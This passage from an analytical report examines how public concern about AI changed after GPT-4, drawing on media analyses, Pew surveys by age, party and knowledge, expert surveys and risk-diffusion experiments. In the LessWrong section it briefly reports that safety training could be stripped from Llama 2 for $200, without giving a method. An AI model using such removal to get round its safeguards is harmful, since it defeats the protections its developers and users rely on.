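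The measure therefore does not account for volume. It is also a poor guide to concern. A sentence predicting that AI will make hacking much worse would probably score about the same as one predicting that AI will end it, because both are about hacking.

The table lists every risk that ranked in the top five for the government, the news or the comments. A dash means the risk was outside that source's top five. Kim and Jung took the government's ranking from an earlier analysis of government guidelines on using generative AI.

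| Risk | Rank in government guidelines | Similarity to news (rank) | Similarity to comments (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | – | 0.576 (1st) | – |
| Misuse | – | 0.558 (2nd) | 0.507 (1st) |
| Industry disruption | – | 0.518 (3rd) | 0.506 (2nd) |
| Governance | – | 0.510 (4th) | 0.492 (3rd) |
| Hallucination (false or nonsensical output) | 2nd | 0.508 (5th) | – |
| Labour market | – | – | 0.483 (4th) |
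| Leakage of sensitive information | 1st | – | 0.482 (5th) |
| Privacy | 3rd | – | – |
| Intellectual property | 4th | – | – |
| Bias | 5th | – | – |

Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified risk but had limited influence, because the subjects they emphasised did not always reappear in the comments. They expect public debate to centre on changes to industry, with less interest in AI ethics or global regulation.

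I find the conclusion believable, but these scores hardly establish it.

News and comments share three of their top five risks. Misuse ranks first among the comments, but the news has a higher similarity score for it. Kim and Jung count a similarity score as meaningful only if it is at least 0.5, and three of the five scores for comments are lower. When they averaged over topics instead of taking the closest match, the comments scored higher than the news on misuse, cybersecurity and industry disruption. They disregarded those averages because all of them were below 0.5.

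The list of risks is a bigger problem for studying GPT-4, because it has no entry for extinction or for machines taking over. The closest entry is governance, whose definition mentions human control over AI. One commenter called ChatGPT a man-made disaster and was reminded of *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on people. Kim and Jung quote this comment as an example of the topic they labelled "cryptocurrencies and damages". If many Koreans shared the fears in the pause letter, this method could easily have missed those fears.

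Kim and Jung also did not compare coverage before and after GPT-4, since they analysed the 18 months as a single block. They acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification, and that comments depend on what editors choose to publish.

### Forums, videos and partisan news

LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, had been a centre of argument about dangerous AI for more than a decade, and its members were among the best-informed people outside the AI laboratories. Researchers collected 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They classed posts about future systems that might destroy humanity as abstract, and posts about what people could do with existing systems, such as writing malware, as tangible.

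A program then classified each post by its similarity to sample sentences of both kinds. On 40 posts that three people also classified, it matched the verdict they agreed on 85 percent of the time. Before they conferred, any two of them agreed only about 80 percent of the time, so the distinction is hard even for people to make.

Posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent after it. A more cautious measure, which scored posts on a scale and left out those the program was unsure about, showed discussion moving towards tangible risks by 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and 0.29 after GPT-4. The GPT-4 shift was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the posts the program classified most confidently. It may also include some of the earlier shift, because the baseline for GPT-4 included posts from before ChatGPT.

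The balance of discussion on this forum shifted towards existing systems, which is a little surprising because the organisers of the pause letter had treated GPT-4 as evidence about more powerful systems to come. One explanation is that GPT-4 did little to change what members already believed about the distant future. The new models also gave them something to experiment on. The researchers' main example of a tangible post reports that anyone with $200 could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Concern about future systems may not have fallen, because the number of abstract posts could have grown even as their share shrank.

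Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, analysed YouTube videos about AI from 2018, when public attention to the subject had briefly peaked. They looked at how much of a threat to society each video described and how well it suggested society could cope. Of the four types they identified, balanced videos and videos that presented no threat were the most common, so alarm was not the usual tone. This gives a rough baseline for 2023, though online video may have changed a lot in those five years.

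YouTube's audience may have had different preferences. According to Kim and Jung, Schwarz analysed 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI in a separate 2024 study and found that people were more likely to watch and comment on those that stressed a threat to society. An audience can amplify a message even if most producers are calm. But people also watch frightening videos for fun, and YouTube's software recommends many of the videos they see.

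Partisan outlets could replace the hazard with a different one. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines how Fox News, the largest right-wing news outlet in the United States, discusses the risks of AI. The threat in the title comes from the supposed politics of chatbots, whereas the signatories of the pause letter worried about loss of control. The title illustrates how a station can apply the word "threat" to a different hazard, but it can't show how common that theme was.

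### Did the stations change the message?

The framework fits this evidence better than the simplest cascade model, in which stations do not alter the signal. In Korea, commenters often discussed different subjects from those the journalists covered. An American newspaper used battle metaphors more freely than the executives it interviewed, and discussion on a forum of AI specialists shifted towards the misuse of current systems.

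Stations may also have described the new technology in familiar terms. In the older American articles that Bryce and colleagues studied, the words "security" and "vulnerability" stood out in technology news, while health news relied more on "harm" and "safety". Korean news about generative AI came closest to cybersecurity. If Korean journalists have similar habits, that result may partly reflect how technology reporters write about risk in general, regardless of the product.

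Researchers who analyse large collections of text usually begin by removing duplicates. Bryce and colleagues started with 520,374 articles and had 283,165 left after removing near-duplicates and making other routine checks. Many of the duplicates exist because newspapers print the same syndicated stories. Deleting them makes sense for studying which subjects the press covers, but it also removes evidence of how often readers may have seen the same warning, and such repetition is central to an availability cascade.

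A better test would follow particular phrases. "Loss of control of our civilization", from the pause letter, is distinctive enough to trace between outlets. One could count how often journalists copied, softened or replaced it, and check whether the audiences of the different versions responded differently. This would require a daily record of news and social media from March to June 2023. Kim and Jung cite two 2023 analyses of social media over short periods, by Leiter and colleagues and by Taecharungroj, but both followed discussion of ChatGPT.

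The Korean collection could already support part of such a test, because every comment belongs to a particular article. Kim and Jung compared the articles and the comments as two separate collections. Matching each comment to its article would show whether frightening articles had more worried comments than articles about Samsung's profits. It would not prove that the articles caused the worry, since anxious people may choose frightening headlines.

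### What counts of text leave out

Bryce and colleagues did not test whether coverage affected what the public believed, and the other analyses also measure what people wrote or watched, which may not reflect how much they feared AI. The Korean investor complaining about short sellers, for example, might be terrified of AI or might never have thought about its dangers. Other people may fear it and write nothing.

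Some opinions were more visible than others, even among people who did write. Kim and Jung collected only the comments with the most net likes, so unpopular views were unlikely to enter their data. On LessWrong, readers vote on posts, and votes from members with a good record count for more. The LessWrong study included posts regardless of score, but members knew that an unwelcome argument might be voted down and seen by few people. If doubters kept quiet for that reason, the discussion would look like agreement, and nobody could tell from the posts alone whether the agreement was real.

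## Which groups grew more worried, according to surveys

Pollsters reach people who never post about AI, and usually let them answer in private. The most useful polls on 2023 come from Pew Research Center, which has asked US adults the same question six times. It asks whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them mostly concerned, mostly excited, or equally both. The results are given here in percent (Pew Research Center, 2026).

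| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern was flat until the end of 2022, rose by 14 points by August 2023, and has stayed within two points of that level since. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, put the margin of error for the December survey at 1.4 points either way. If the August margin was similar, the margin on the change is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2 points. The pollsters also used the same wording and method in both surveys. (In 2021 they asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and since August 2024 some people have answered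 by telephone.)

In August 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) got answers from 87 percent of the panel members it approached. Its cumulative response rate, which also counts people who refused to join the panel or dropped out of it, was only 3 percent. People who join survey panels may feel differently about technology from people who don't. That should distort both surveys about equally, so the change in worry between them is more trustworthy than the level of worry in either one.

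Respondents filled in a web form alone and had little reason to feign worry, so a purely reputational cascade, in which people profess worry to protect their standing, cannot account for much of the rise. They could still have become sincerely worried because of someone else who was pretending.

People can become "more concerned than excited" by losing excitement, without growing more worried. Between the two surveys, the share who felt both equally fell by 10 points and the share who were mostly excited fell by 5. Some of these people may have become more afraid, while others may have tried a chatbot and been disappointed. The question also doesn't measure whether people who were already concerned became more so.

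### Concern about what?

The question does not mention extinction or any particular product. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), job loss was already one of the top reasons for concern in 2021. Chatbots aren't the first thing many people think of when they hear "AI". In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), a poll of 1,000 Americans five months after GPT-4's release, respondents defined AI in their own words and then picked the type that had first come to mind. Only 13 percent picked text generation tools.

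Some members of the public already shared the fears in the pause letter before GPT-4. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) quotes a woman in her 60s who wrote in November 2021 that she had read scientists' warnings that robots could soon make decisions beyond human control. She would presumably have counted as concerned in August 2023, though she may have learned very little from GPT-4.

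Small differences in wording also matter a great deal. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 50 percent of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37 percent called it good for society. Five months earlier, half of American adults had said that the growth of AI in daily life left them more concerned than excited. Both results can be true, but because the questions differed, comparing them would not show whether opinion had changed.

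### Eight crowded months

The December survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out 86 days after that survey ended and 139 days before the August survey began. The 14-point rise therefore combines the effects of both models, the public warnings and anything else that changed people's minds in those months. Tech Brew (2025) plausibly links the rise to ChatGPT, but the figures would look the same if the warnings had caused most of it.

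A weekly survey with the same question each time could narrow this down, but it would give only two or three readings between GPT-4's release and the first reports of the pause letter.

The period before the rise is more informative. Public concern rose by only one point between November 2021 and December 2022, although the Metaculus forecasters had grown much more confident of human-level AI by then. People who followed the technology closely reacted first, which is consistent with both accounts.

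We can ask which groups responded to the whole series of events, and whether they differed in trust and expected benefit or in how much they knew. Nobody can say how much of the rise in worry was due to GPT-4.

### Young and old

Age has the fullest published record. The table gives the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | December 2022 | August 2023 | Change | June 2026 |
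|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | +13 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | +14 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | +16 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | +16 | 59 |

The gap in worry between the oldest and youngest groups was 16 points in December 2022 and 19 points in August 2023. Most of it therefore predates the events of 2023, so it does not show that those events mainly frightened older people.

Concern rose by 3 points more in the oldest group than in the youngest. Whether that difference could be chance depends on the surveys' margins of error. For December, Kennedy and colleagues give margins of 2.5 points for people aged 65 and over and 4.3 points for people under 30, of whom only 930 took part. This report assumes that the August margins were the same.

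1. The margin on the older group's change is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points.
2. The margin on the younger group's change is √(4.3² + 4.3²), or 6.1 points.
3. The margin on the difference between the two changes is √(3.5² + 6.1²), or 7.0 points.

Concern therefore rose 3 points more among older people than among younger people, with a margin of error of 7 points. The true increase could have been as much as 10 points larger among older people or 4 points larger among younger people.

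This calculation treats the two surveys as if they had questioned different people. But the pollsters use a standing panel, and most members probably answered both times, which makes a change easier to measure. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference would shrink to about 5 points, which is still too wide. The increase within each age group is at least twice its margin, so worry rose in every group, and by about the same amount as far as anyone can tell.

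Worry rose evenly across age groups, which fits neither account well. If signal value explained the rise, some ages would probably have learned more than others. If people were copying those around them, worry might have risen unevenly, because the young and the old tend to watch different people and read different things. The even rise looks more like a response to news that reached all ages, but it can't show whether people were reacting to news about a machine's abilities or about other people's fear.

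### Those who had heard a lot, a little or nothing

Cascade models predict that people with good information of their own will keep their views, while less informed people will adopt the majority's.

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) compares people by how much they had heard about AI. Among those who had heard a lot, the share who were mostly concerned rose by 16 points, from 31 to 47 percent. Among those who had heard a little, it rose by 19 points, to 58 percent. The group sizes suggest a margin of error of about 4.5 points for the 3-point difference between these increases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

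People also moved between the groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the share who had heard a lot rose from 26 to 33 percent, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15 to 10 percent. The group that had heard a lot probably did not become more worried just because worried people joined it. If the newcomers had been as concerned as people who had heard a little were in December, and nobody had changed their mind, concern in the group would have risen by less than 2 points.

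The pollsters did not publish a figure for people who had heard nothing at all, but the other figures imply one. In December, *x* must satisfy

0.26 × 31 + 0.59 × 39 + 0.15*x* = 38

which gives about 46 percent. The same calculation for August gives about 40 percent. The apparent fall means little, because rounding alone could shift the August figure by more than ten points. But for this group's concern to have risen as much as the others' did, nearly all the rounding errors would have to lean the same way. People whom the news had not reached seem to have become little or no more worried.

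Respondents who had still heard nothing about AI in August 2023 are the nearest thing to a control group in these surveys, but a poor one, because they were probably unusual in other ways. Their calm is good evidence that inattention explains some of the lack of alarm. It helps less in deciding between the two accounts, because people who have heard nothing about AI have not heard other people's worries about it either.

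For the same reason, having heard a lot about AI is a doubtful measure of private information. Kennedy and colleagues used a better one in December 2022, when they asked people to identify six everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and playlist recommendations. Thirty percent got all six right, and 31 percent of that group were mostly concerned about AI, compared with 42 percent of those who got two or fewer right.

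These figures measure worry at a single point in time, so they can't show whose views changed. But many of the same panel members answered again in August, and a researcher with the individual answers could check whether those who had done well on the quiz changed their minds less than the rest. That analysis would test the cascade prediction better than anything now in print, but nobody seems to have published it.

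### Men, women and race

In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men rated health and environmental hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Researchers usually explain this "white male effect" by saying that white men have had more control over technology, have benefited more from it, and are more inclined to trust the people who run it. If that explanation is right and applies to AI, white men's concern should have risen least in 2023.

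No published figures break down the change by gender and race together, so the prediction remains untested. Figures for levels of concern at a single point in time are easier to find. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analysed 5,255 responses to the August 2024 survey. It used a statistical method to sort people into four groups with similar patterns of answers to nine questions about AI, six of them on specific risks such as impersonation and job loss. The most alarmed group contained 29.1 percent of adults and the least concerned 10.6 percent. The largest group, at 42.8 percent, was very concerned but not extremely so.

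Men had about twice women's odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the largest group, but were about as likely as women to be in the most alarmed group. Much of the gender gap therefore seems to come from a minority of relaxed men rather than from men in general.

The results on race only partly fit the prediction. Black respondents had 40 percent higher odds than white respondents of being in the most alarmed group rather than the largest one, as predicted. But Hispanic respondents had 64 percent higher odds than white respondents of being in the least concerned group, the opposite of what the white male effect implies. Rafe and colleagues estimated the effects of race and gender separately, so their results can't show whether white men in particular stand out. All the background characteristics together explained very little of which group a person belonged to.

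Some of the gender gap may come from differences in information. In the December 2022 survey, 37 percent of men but only 17 percent of women said they had heard a lot about AI, and people who had heard a lot were less likely to be concerned. Attributing the gap to trust or control would require comparing men and women who were similarly familiar with AI.

The most alarmed group also rated six road hazards, including speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than any other group did, although on some it was barely ahead of the largest group. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that people's worries about different risks reflect a general outlook. If so, many people who told pollsters they were very worried about AI would also have been worried about some other technology, which is a good reason to pay more attention to changes in concern than to its level.

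### Party and trust

Republicans and Democrats trust different institutions, so comparing them is a rough test of the framework's claim that people judge a risk partly by who manages it.

Party made little difference to how much concern about AI grew by 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who were mostly concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023. The share in the whole country also rose by 15 points, so it must have risen by roughly as much among everyone else. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in both years.

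After that the parties moved in opposite directions. By June 2025 concern had fallen from 59 to 50 percent among Republicans and risen to 51 percent among Democrats. Both parties had seen AI models improve and had been exposed to the publicity, so it is hard to explain the divergence by the models' capabilities or the amount of news coverage.

Trust in the government is a more promising explanation. A Republican president took office in January 2025. That March, 54 percent of Republicans told the pollsters they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Democrats put more trust in the European Union. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubts about the US government's ability to regulate AI as a reversal of the earlier pattern. These results are roughly what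 one would expect if people become calmer about a technology when they trust the officials in charge of it.

This explanation has two problems. First, the gap in concern closed without reversing, even though the gap in trust was 18 points in the Republicans' favour. Second, a cascade can stay within a group. If Republicans listened to Republican politicians who were enthusiastic about AI, and Democrats to politicians who were not, each party could have drifted towards its own leaders' view without anyone thinking about how well the government was managing AI. Two parties and a handful of surveys are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

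It also matters whom people regard as the manager of the risk. In 2021, most Republicans worried more that the government would regulate new technologies too much than too little, while most Democrats worried more about too little regulation. When people who worry about too much regulation say they trust a government to "regulate AI effectively", some may mean that they trust it to leave the companies alone.

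### Does using a chatbot help?

The framework allows direct experience of a hazard to either calm or alarm people, so surveys can show which happened here but can't refute the framework. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults were using chatbots by February 2026, up substantially from the summer of 2024, and that roughly a quarter used them every day. As millions of people got used to the technology, the overall share of adults who were mostly concerned barely changed, going from 51 to 52 percent over almost the same period.

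Adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, became both more familiar with them and more worried. The share who were concerned rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share who were mostly excited fell from 19 to 11 percent. The group was as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as helped it. Familiarity doesn't seem to have reassured this group, but group figures don't show how individuals changed, so the young people who became worried could be mainly those who avoid chatbots.

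Concern about jobs is a more likely reason. In 2024, 61 percent of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 73 percent did, the largest increase of any age group. Students who use a chatbot every day may be well placed to see which entry-level work it could do. That would count as learning from the technology, but about job losses rather than the danger described in the extinction statement.

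Perceived benefit also matters, at least for how people feel about AI as a whole. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as creating jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. When the statements' average ratings were compared, one rated a standard deviation more useful scored about 0.71 standard deviations higher on overall value, and one rated a standard deviation riskier scored 0.50 lower. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference.

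People mostly learned from GPT-4 that powerful AI was nearer than they had supposed. That news could worry them even if, as the last finding suggests, likelihood has no bearing on how people feel about a development, because Brauner and colleagues compared different statements at one time. Someone may dislike the idea of machines deciding court cases whether or not she expects it to happen, and still start to worry when it suddenly looks likely.

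### AI researchers

AI researchers had more private information than anyone else. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023, before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from about 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at about 5 percent.

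Researchers as a group therefore seem to have concluded that powerful AI would arrive sooner, but not that it was more likely to be fatal. Hinton was not typical, because he changed his mind about the timing and also raised the alarm about the danger. The public became more worried about the danger while well-informed people's level of worry stayed the same, which is one of the few results in these surveys that fits a cascade better than signal value.

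The survey evidence is still weak. People tend to answer questions about tiny probabilities with round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent while many individual opinions change. The two surveys also sampled partly different people. The public answered a question about daily life and may have been reacting to the threat to its jobs. A researcher's private information about neural networks is not much help in judging that threat.

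Researchers also start out less concerned than the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same kind of statements to 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. In a 2025 Pew comparison in the United States, experts were about three times as likely to be mostly excited as mostly concerned, while the public was far more likely to be mostly concerned. Men among those experts were much more optimistic than women, which suggests that a difference in knowledge can't fully explain the gender gap.

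People who work in AI may worry less about it for reasons other than knowledge. Those who expected AI to be a disaster may have been less likely to choose the career, and those who chose it have much to gain from AI's success. Among lay people, the link between knowledge and worry is also mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier.

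### Other countries

Most surveys outside the United States measured opinion only once. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, where a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited and 42 percent felt both equally. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Australia, Italy, Greece and Brazil. With Greece and Brazil in that group, the results give no sign that English-speaking countries were especially alarmed, even though the pause letter, the extinction statement and much of the early coverage appeared in English.

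Opinion may have changed a lot in Brazil. In a 2021 survey of eight countries by Kelley and colleagues, summarised by Brauner and colleagues, Brazilians, Indians and Nigerians were among those who found AI exciting, while Americans and Australians were more often worried. South Koreans stood out for finding it useful, which fits the talk of shares and gadgets in Korean news comments. But Kelley and colleagues asked people to choose words that described AI, so we cannot tell from the two surveys whether Brazilians became more worried or would have given both answers in the same year.

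Across the 25 countries, older people, women, people with less education and people who used the internet less were particularly likely to be mostly concerned. Several of these groups probably knew less about AI, as they did in the American survey of December 2022. That would fit both a cascade, in which the less informed rely on others, and the older finding that people fear hazards they don't understand.

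### Who is most worried in 2026

The groups that were most worried in 2023 are no longer clearly the most worried. In August 2023, people aged 65 and over were 19 points more likely than those under 30 to be mostly concerned. By June 2026, the gap was 4 points, which is within the margin of error for groups of that size, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned.

Concern in that last age group fell from 59 to 47 percent, a drop much too large to be due to chance. The share who were mostly excited rose only from 7 to 8 percent, so nearly all the net movement was towards mixed feelings. People of this age were no less worried about employment, since 72 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, slightly more than in 2024. The reason for the fall in concern is unclear. Greater trust in the government might explain some of it if many of them are Republicans, but no published figures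 combine age with party.

The national figure of about 50 percent therefore hides large movements in opposite directions. Oddly, the total has also not risen, even though the models of 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4. One explanation is signal value. People who learned in 2023 to expect rapid progress, and then saw it, had little reason to revise their opinion again. But it is just as possible that many of them stopped paying attention, or that they became more worried but could not say so because they had already chosen the most worried answer available.

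## Experiments on how alarm passes between people

People who grew more worried in 2023 had usually heard about GPT-4 and about other people's fears at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can tell people about one without the other.

A direct test of the two accounts would need four groups: one that sees what GPT-4 can do, one that learns that its peers are worried, one that gets both, and one that gets neither. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. The nearest substitutes are experiments in which people pass news about a chemical or a power plant along a chain, guessing games played for money, and a few studies in which people read or heard warnings about AI.

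### News about a chemical

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose side effects are disputed. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. Almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan beforehand. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles from a Google search, some alarming and some reassuring. That person then discussed triclosan with the second for as long as they liked, the second talked to the third, and so on.

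Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the end, all distorted. People further along added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also diverged: one focused on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. On average, 53 percent of the content of one chain's message was missing from another's at the first position, and 87 percent was missing at the tenth.

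Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. Moussaïd and colleagues counted the statements that made triclosan sound dangerous (negative) or safe (positive), and called the negative share of these the message's "signal", which is not the same as signal value. According to the curves they fitted, the tenth speaker made about 24 percent as many negative statements as the first, but only 11 percent as many positive ones. Late listeners therefore heard far fewer negative statements than early ones, but these made up a larger share of the statements counted.

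People tended to change the message to suit their own opinion, though the correlation was weak (0.25). They were also influenced by what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this influence with a simple equation, in which all quantities run from 0 to 1:

new rating = old rating + *s* × (negative share of the message − old rating)

They estimated *s* at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative would move to 0.58.

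However, the line fitted to the data includes a constant that the equation leaves out. When a message was as negative as the listener's starting rating, the line predicts that her rating fell by 0.14. The average participant started at about 0.65, so the line predicts a rise only if more than 96 percent of the positive and negative statements she heard were negative. The messages clearly became more lopsided, but it is much less clear that the listeners became more afraid. The before and after ratings are also hard to compare because people didn't know what triclosan was, so the first questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead.

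Computer simulations based on the same idea suggest that, in longer chains, even a balanced message soon comes to reflect people's worry if everyone is already worried. If everyone is neutral, small random changes can still build up until the message is strongly positive or strongly negative. Two towns that start with the same news and the same opinions could therefore end up disagreeing.

This supports the framework's claim that amplification stations alter what they pass on, and the drift between chains resembles the local variation that cascade models predict. But the listeners received arguments and the speaker's attitude in the same conversation, so the experiment does not show which influenced them. Frightened people may not amplify risk more, either. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study, used the same six articles and found the effect its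 title describes.

### Dread, knowledge and a second look at the articles

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared nuclear energy, which people dread, with food additives, which they dread less. Its 154 participants formed 14 chains, seven on each topic, and passed on written messages, so tone of voice played no part. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements.

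At each step, people dropped more than a third of the statements they had received and distorted over 40 percent. The messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall (74 percent of the positive and negative statements were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives). Negativity rose significantly along the chain for nuclear energy but not for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics, but this is less well supported than the difference in overall negativity, because a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.622).

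The participants in this experiment did become more worried. They rated the same topic before and after, and the average rating rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose about equally for both topics, so dread seems to have affected what people wrote more than how much they changed their minds.

Each chain split in two at the sixth position, where one person read only the fifth person's message and another also read the four original documents. Those who saw the documents distorted 20 percent of what they passed on, compared with 61 percent for those who did not, and added more new material. Yet their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative than the others'.

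If that result holds, it counts against the simplest cascade model, in which the documents should have stopped the cascade. It would also help explain why a correction such as Martínez's re-analysis of GPT-4's bar exam ranking might change so little. But the comparison included only seven people on each branch, so the test could have missed a useful calming effect from the documents.

Jagiello and Hills asked people how much they already knew about the topic and divided them into thirds by their answers. The correlation between the negativity of the message people received and their change of opinion was 0.54 in the least knowledgeable third and 0.34 in the most knowledgeable. A cascade model predicts this difference, which also fits the steady estimates of extinction risk in the surveys of AI researchers. But the knowledge was self-reported, and people who call themselves well informed may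 just be more stubborn. Jagiello and Hills also did not ask how much people trusted the nuclear industry or the food regulators, and the framework would treat that trust as at least as important as knowledge.

### When reassurance spreads faster

Reassurance can spread faster than alarm, contrary to what the chains might suggest. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, people connected in a network sent their neighbours signals that they were safe or in danger, while a disaster might or might not be coming. An informant could send out an accurate alert, but safe signals still spread faster than danger signals, and false reassurance spread faster than true warnings.

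A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, let people play several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance reached more people than true warnings did in the first round, but fewer in later rounds.

The task may explain why these results differ from those of the chains. People summarising articles about a chemical probably remember the cancer better than the safety tests, whereas people deciding whether to flee have a reason to hope that everything is fine. The players could also learn from earlier rounds, but people who read the extinction statement had no record of how often such warnings come true.

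### Guessing games for money

People exchange words in all these experiments, but economists have also tested what happens when people share only their guesses. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) describes an experiment in which each participant privately saw a draw from a hidden urn, which was one of two possible kinds. Participants then took turns guessing aloud which kind it was, and earned money if they were right. Each could hear the earlier guesses but not see the earlier draws, much like the residents signing the petition.

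In most rounds where the early guesses clearly favoured one urn, a cascade formed, meaning that later participants guessed that urn even when their own draw pointed to the other. In the remaining rounds, at least one participant must have trusted their own draw over the earlier guesses or made a mistake. The cascades are clear evidence that people will copy others without knowing their reasons.

How readily people follow the crowd is less certain. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether people weigh the available information as the theory says, and found little evidence that they do. A much cruder rule, "follow your own signal", explained the choices far better. The two findings can be reconciled because a person's own draw often agrees with the crowd, and then both rules lead to the same guess. A run of identical guesses can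 therefore look like a cascade even if several of the people guessing were not copying anyone.

Laboratory cascades are also short-lived. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues used longer sequences of guesses and saw cascades collapse soon after forming, then form again. When the next cascade favored the opposite answer, the switch was usually from wrong to right.

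Unlike the cascades in these games, public concern about AI in the United States has stayed close to its 2023 level. This is some evidence against an informational cascade of the laboratory kind. But each player in these games receives her own new draw, and the cascade breaks when players trust their draws. Few members of the public get independent evidence about whether AI will be catastrophic, so a cascade among them could last much longer.

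Experience may protect people from copying a mistake. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, compared professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with students across more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals joined fewer cascades on the wrong answer. Their work involves interpreting other people's trades, so their skill may lie in judging how much a crowd knows rather than in knowing more about the subject. AI researchers know more about AI than the public does, but they may not be better at judging how much a crowd knows.

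These games leave out reputation almost entirely. A person who doubts a warning about human extinction might worry about seeming callous, which isn't a concern for someone guessing the wrong urn.

### Reading about AI

The three largest experiments on AI itself are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed.

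The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the scale. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
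| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing existential harm. The effect is fairly convincing on the five-point scale, where it is about 7 percent of the range, but weak on the ten-point scale. People did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms, which they always rated as more likely than existential ones.

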